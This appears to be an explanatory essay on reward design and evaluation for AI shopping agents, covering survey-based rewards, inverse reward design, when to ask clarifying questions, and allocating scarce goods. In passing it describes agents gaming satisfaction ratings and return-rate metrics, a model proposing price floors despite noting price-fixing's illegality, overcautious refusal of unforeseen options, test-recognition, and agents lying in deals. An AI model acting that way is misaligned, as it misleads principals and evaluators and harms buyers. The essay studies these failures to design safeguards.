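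Developers could instead reward the agent based on whether the principal kept the product, whether they still use it, and what they say about it a few weeks later. These measures can reflect problems that the listing never mentioned, such as a noisy fan or a missing cable.

Survey answers arrive late, though. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases a day and its developer surveys people after six weeks, it will have made 420,000 purchases before the first answers come back. The answers are also noisy. If satisfaction scores out of ten have a standard deviation of 2 across purchases, the developer would need about 1,570 answers for each of two versions of an agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between them. No single principal buys that much, so the developer has to pool answers from many people, and the agent learns what pleases them on average.

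Each measure also creates its own incentive. An agent rewarded for few returns could buy from shops that don't accept them. Even if it doesn't, low return rates make the agent look better than it is, because people keep disappointing things that are too cheap to send back and value things more once they own them (the endowment effect). Rewarding repeat use favours things people use often, such as games, over things they rarely use but need, such as smoke alarms. Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure for the agent to influence. It can mention how much money it saved or ask when the user is in a good mood, and it may learn to do both, just as assistants trained on human ratings learn to be agreeable.

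Some of this can be prevented if someone other than the agent runs the survey, at a time the agent can't choose, and asks about facts such as whether the printer is still plugged in. But even an honest answer covers only the product the agent bought, so a buyer who is happy with printer C doesn't know that printer B would have been better.

Measuring over longer periods is still worthwhile, because short-term measures can mislead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point to research suggesting that social networks that optimise for clicks may damage long-term engagement. They recommend that designers look beyond a task's score to the wider returns it contributes to. They compare this to selling a firm to its manager, who then has a reason to care about everything that affects its value.

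### The objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield and Koh compare rewards with contracts, drawing on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's explanation of why contracts have gaps. Nobody can foresee every event, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything. Designers of rewards face similar limits, so they should expect rewards to be misspecified routinely. People also sometimes leave a contract open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather settle the details then.

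Contracts between people are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligned agents will need some way to consult these outside norms.

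Language models are trained on a lot of text about such norms, so they can often infer the missing terms. But inferring the terms isn't enough if nothing makes the models comply. For example, Claude Opus 5 identified that price-fixing could be illegal but later proposed price floors.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a mathematical version of reading an objective in context. The agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

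P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

A larger β means a more careful designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each possible true reward is, given the stated reward.

For example, a principal who asks for the cheapest printer may be thinking only of new printers with warranties. The agent finds a refurbished printer for $40 that has no warranty but is otherwise identical to a new one at $90. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the principal doesn't care about warranties and a 30% chance that a warranty is worth $80 to them. Every printer the principal had in mind came with a warranty, so they would have given the same instruction either way. The agent therefore learns nothing about warranties from the instruction, and the odds stay at 70 to 30.

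An agent that takes the instruction literally buys the refurbished printer. So does one that maximises the average reward, because a 70% chance of gaining $50 outweighs a 30% chance of losing $30. An agent that guards against the worst case buys the new one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning for their experiments because an agent that maximises the average reward behaves as if it were certain of that average.

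"Inverse Reward Design" tested this idea in a simulated grid whose designer had planned for dirt and grass but not for lava. An agent that followed the stated reward literally often walked into the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided it reliably in the simple versions. The second agent did less well when an error-prone classifier had to identify the terrain first. Its caution also has a drawback, since an agent that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A shopping agent of this kind might refuse a better type of printer only because nobody had mentioned it.

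Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors proposed the assistance game in 2016. In this game, a person and an agent share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has a reason to keep learning by asking questions and accepting corrections. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its agent lists several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question, and asks only if the answer should improve the result enough to justify asking. On simulated household tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

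Assistance games assume that the agent shares the principal's reward. If the supplier earns a commission, a very similar agent could use everything it learns about the principal to sell them printer C.

### When to ask the principal

The value of a question is the expected result with the answer minus the expected result without it. In the warranty example, buying the refurbished printer without asking gains $26 on average. If the agent asks first, it buys that printer only when the warranty doesn't matter, and the average gain is $35. The question is therefore worth $9. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks a question whenever its value exceeds the cost to the user.

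A simple rule covers the common case of two close options. Let m be the lead of the best option over the runner-up, and suppose the agent's estimate of that lead is equally likely to be too high or too low by e. If e is smaller than m, the best option stays ahead and an answer can't change the choice. If e is larger, then half the time the runner-up is really better, by e − m. A full answer is therefore worth (e − m)/2, and the agent should ask if this exceeds the question's cost c:

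e > m + 2c

The agent misled by printer C's listing estimated a surplus of $75 for C and $70 for B, so m is $5. If its estimate for C could be off by $40 and a question takes $1 worth of the buyer's attention, the agent should ask, because 40 is far more than 7. The question is worth $17.50 on average. If the listing praised photo quality, the agent might ask whether the buyer prints enough photos to pay $55 more for C. The buyer says no, the estimated surplus for C falls to its true value, $35, and the agent buys B, which leaves the buyer $35 better off than C would have. The agent needn't ask about A, which trails both of the others by at least $50.

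Acting before asking is sometimes cheaper. If returning the refurbished printer costs $5, and the principal would want to return it 30% of the time, correcting the mistake costs $1.50 on average, which is less than a $2 question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent also worked out that asking often had no benefit when users could easily correct its answers. The same reasoning favours asking before buying a non-refundable ticket.

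Counting questions is a poor way to measure how much attention they demand from the user. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) give more weight to questions that are hard to read, that the user has already answered or that the agent could look up. They tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

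The evidence for calculating the value of each question is mixed. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests that included flights and online shopping. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it for customer service, it earned slightly less reward than unlimited asking (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and required slightly more attention. Their version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user rather than how much it would improve the purchase, so it wasn't a full test of the rule. Still, a plain limit on questions is easier to implement correctly.

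The rule also requires an agent to gauge how wrong it might be and act accordingly. Pochampally found that every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Rewording the same question changed how often a model went ahead by up to 52.5 percentage points. The models followed explicit rules well, so developers would probably do better to have ordinary software compare the top two estimates and tell the agent to ask if they are within, say, $30 of each other.

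### Sharing out scarce goods without prices

Aldridge (2026) notes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that agents now have common standards for using tools, paying and proving their identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce item.

People who already own things can trade them without money. In a method called top trading cycles, everyone points to the owner of the item they want most. Ana might want Ben's book, while Ben wants Cleo's and Cleo wants Ana's. No two of them would swap, but all three get their first choice if each gives their book to the person who wants it. Those three then leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items. The result is efficient, nobody ends up worse off than they started, and nobody gains by lying about what they want.

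Nobody owns a clinic appointment beforehand, so appointments need another method of allocation. One is to give everyone the same number of tokens to spend on chances of getting various goods. This removes the advantage of wealth without distributional weights. But tokens measure need only if people have several things to spend them on, because everyone will bid all their tokens if a single appointment is the only thing on offer.

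In *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), Aldridge simulated ten shopping agents competing for a limited release of ten different headphones, one of each. The agents were sets of preference weights, not working language models. Each reported how much its user cared about six features, such as comfort and battery life. An algorithm found the single scale on which the headphones differed most, roughly from basic to premium, and matched the agents whose users cared most about that scale with the headphones that scored highest on it.

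With ten fairly typical shoppers, the algorithm reported failure. All ten wanted headphones toward the premium end, and only six pairs were above average, so on that scale no assignment could make everyone better off than the average random draw. Aldridge then replaced four of the shoppers with others who had contrary tastes. The match achieved 99.1% of the greatest possible total utility, but it left a student on a budget worse off than a random draw would. A search of all 3.6 million assignments took 16.5 seconds and found one that beat a random draw for everyone. The student could also have turned a loss of 9.6 points into a gain of 24.1 by misreporting their preferences.

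Across 100 random markets, an average of 1.56 agents in ten did worse than they would on average from a random draw. The figure was 1.48 when agents took turns in random order, each choosing its favourite from what was left. Taking turns seems the better default for a small release because it is easy to explain and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it ignores how badly each person needs the good, so it is a poor fit for a clinic.

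Money can still influence who gets what when goods are allocated without prices. Someone could enter a lottery with a thousand agents unless the seller limits each person to one entry, and winners can resell what they get. A queue would favor whoever has the fastest software. Prices also give producers a reason to make more of something scarce, which a lottery doesn't.

### Comparing an agent's score with people's rankings

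All these designs need a test that doesn't assume the agent's score is right. A developer could have two versions of an agent shop for people who need a printer, then give each person both printers to use for two weeks. The participants would know the prices but not which version chose which printer or how it scored. They would then rank the outcomes, including buying nothing, and take into account the money left over. They need to use the printers first because, as Saracay and colleagues found, people often can't judge features they have never encountered.

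For the three printers, the informed buyer's ranking is B, C, A. The table compares it with the rankings that different scores would produce.

| Score | Its ranking | Pairs ranked as the buyer ranks them | Buyer's loss from its first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent budget | A, B, C | 1 of 3 | $50 |
| 10% commission | C, B, A | 2 of 3 | $35 |
| Agent's estimated surplus | C, B, A | 2 of 3 | $35 |
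| True surplus | B, C, A | 3 of 3 | $0 |

Two of these scores agree with the buyer on most pairs but still rank the wrong printer first. Testing must therefore focus on the options the agent chooses, where the optimizer's curse and flattering listings also cause the most harm. The developer should repeat the test after each round of training. If the score is working as intended, people will prefer the purchases of a new version that scores higher. If they prefer the old version's purchases instead, training has exploited a gap between the score and people's preferences.

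The test also needs enough people to detect a preference. If 60% of people prefer one version, a study with about 200 participants has an 80% chance of detecting it. Project Deal had 28. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing new payoffs and wordings for each test, so that a developer can't train a model to recognise the test and behave well only during it. For an agent that sells or negotiates, the people on the other side of its deals should rank the outcomes too, since its principal may be happy with a price that the agent got by lying.

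Developers should report the monetary score and the human rankings separately, because buyers can't weigh the two for themselves if they see only a single blended score. Zhang and colleagues report task reward and attention separately because users differ in how much they mind being interrupted. A developer might report that a new version saves $18 per purchase and that 43% of people prefer what it buys to what the old version bought. A buyer who mainly wants to save money could reasonably choose the new version, and one who cares more about the printer could keep the old one.
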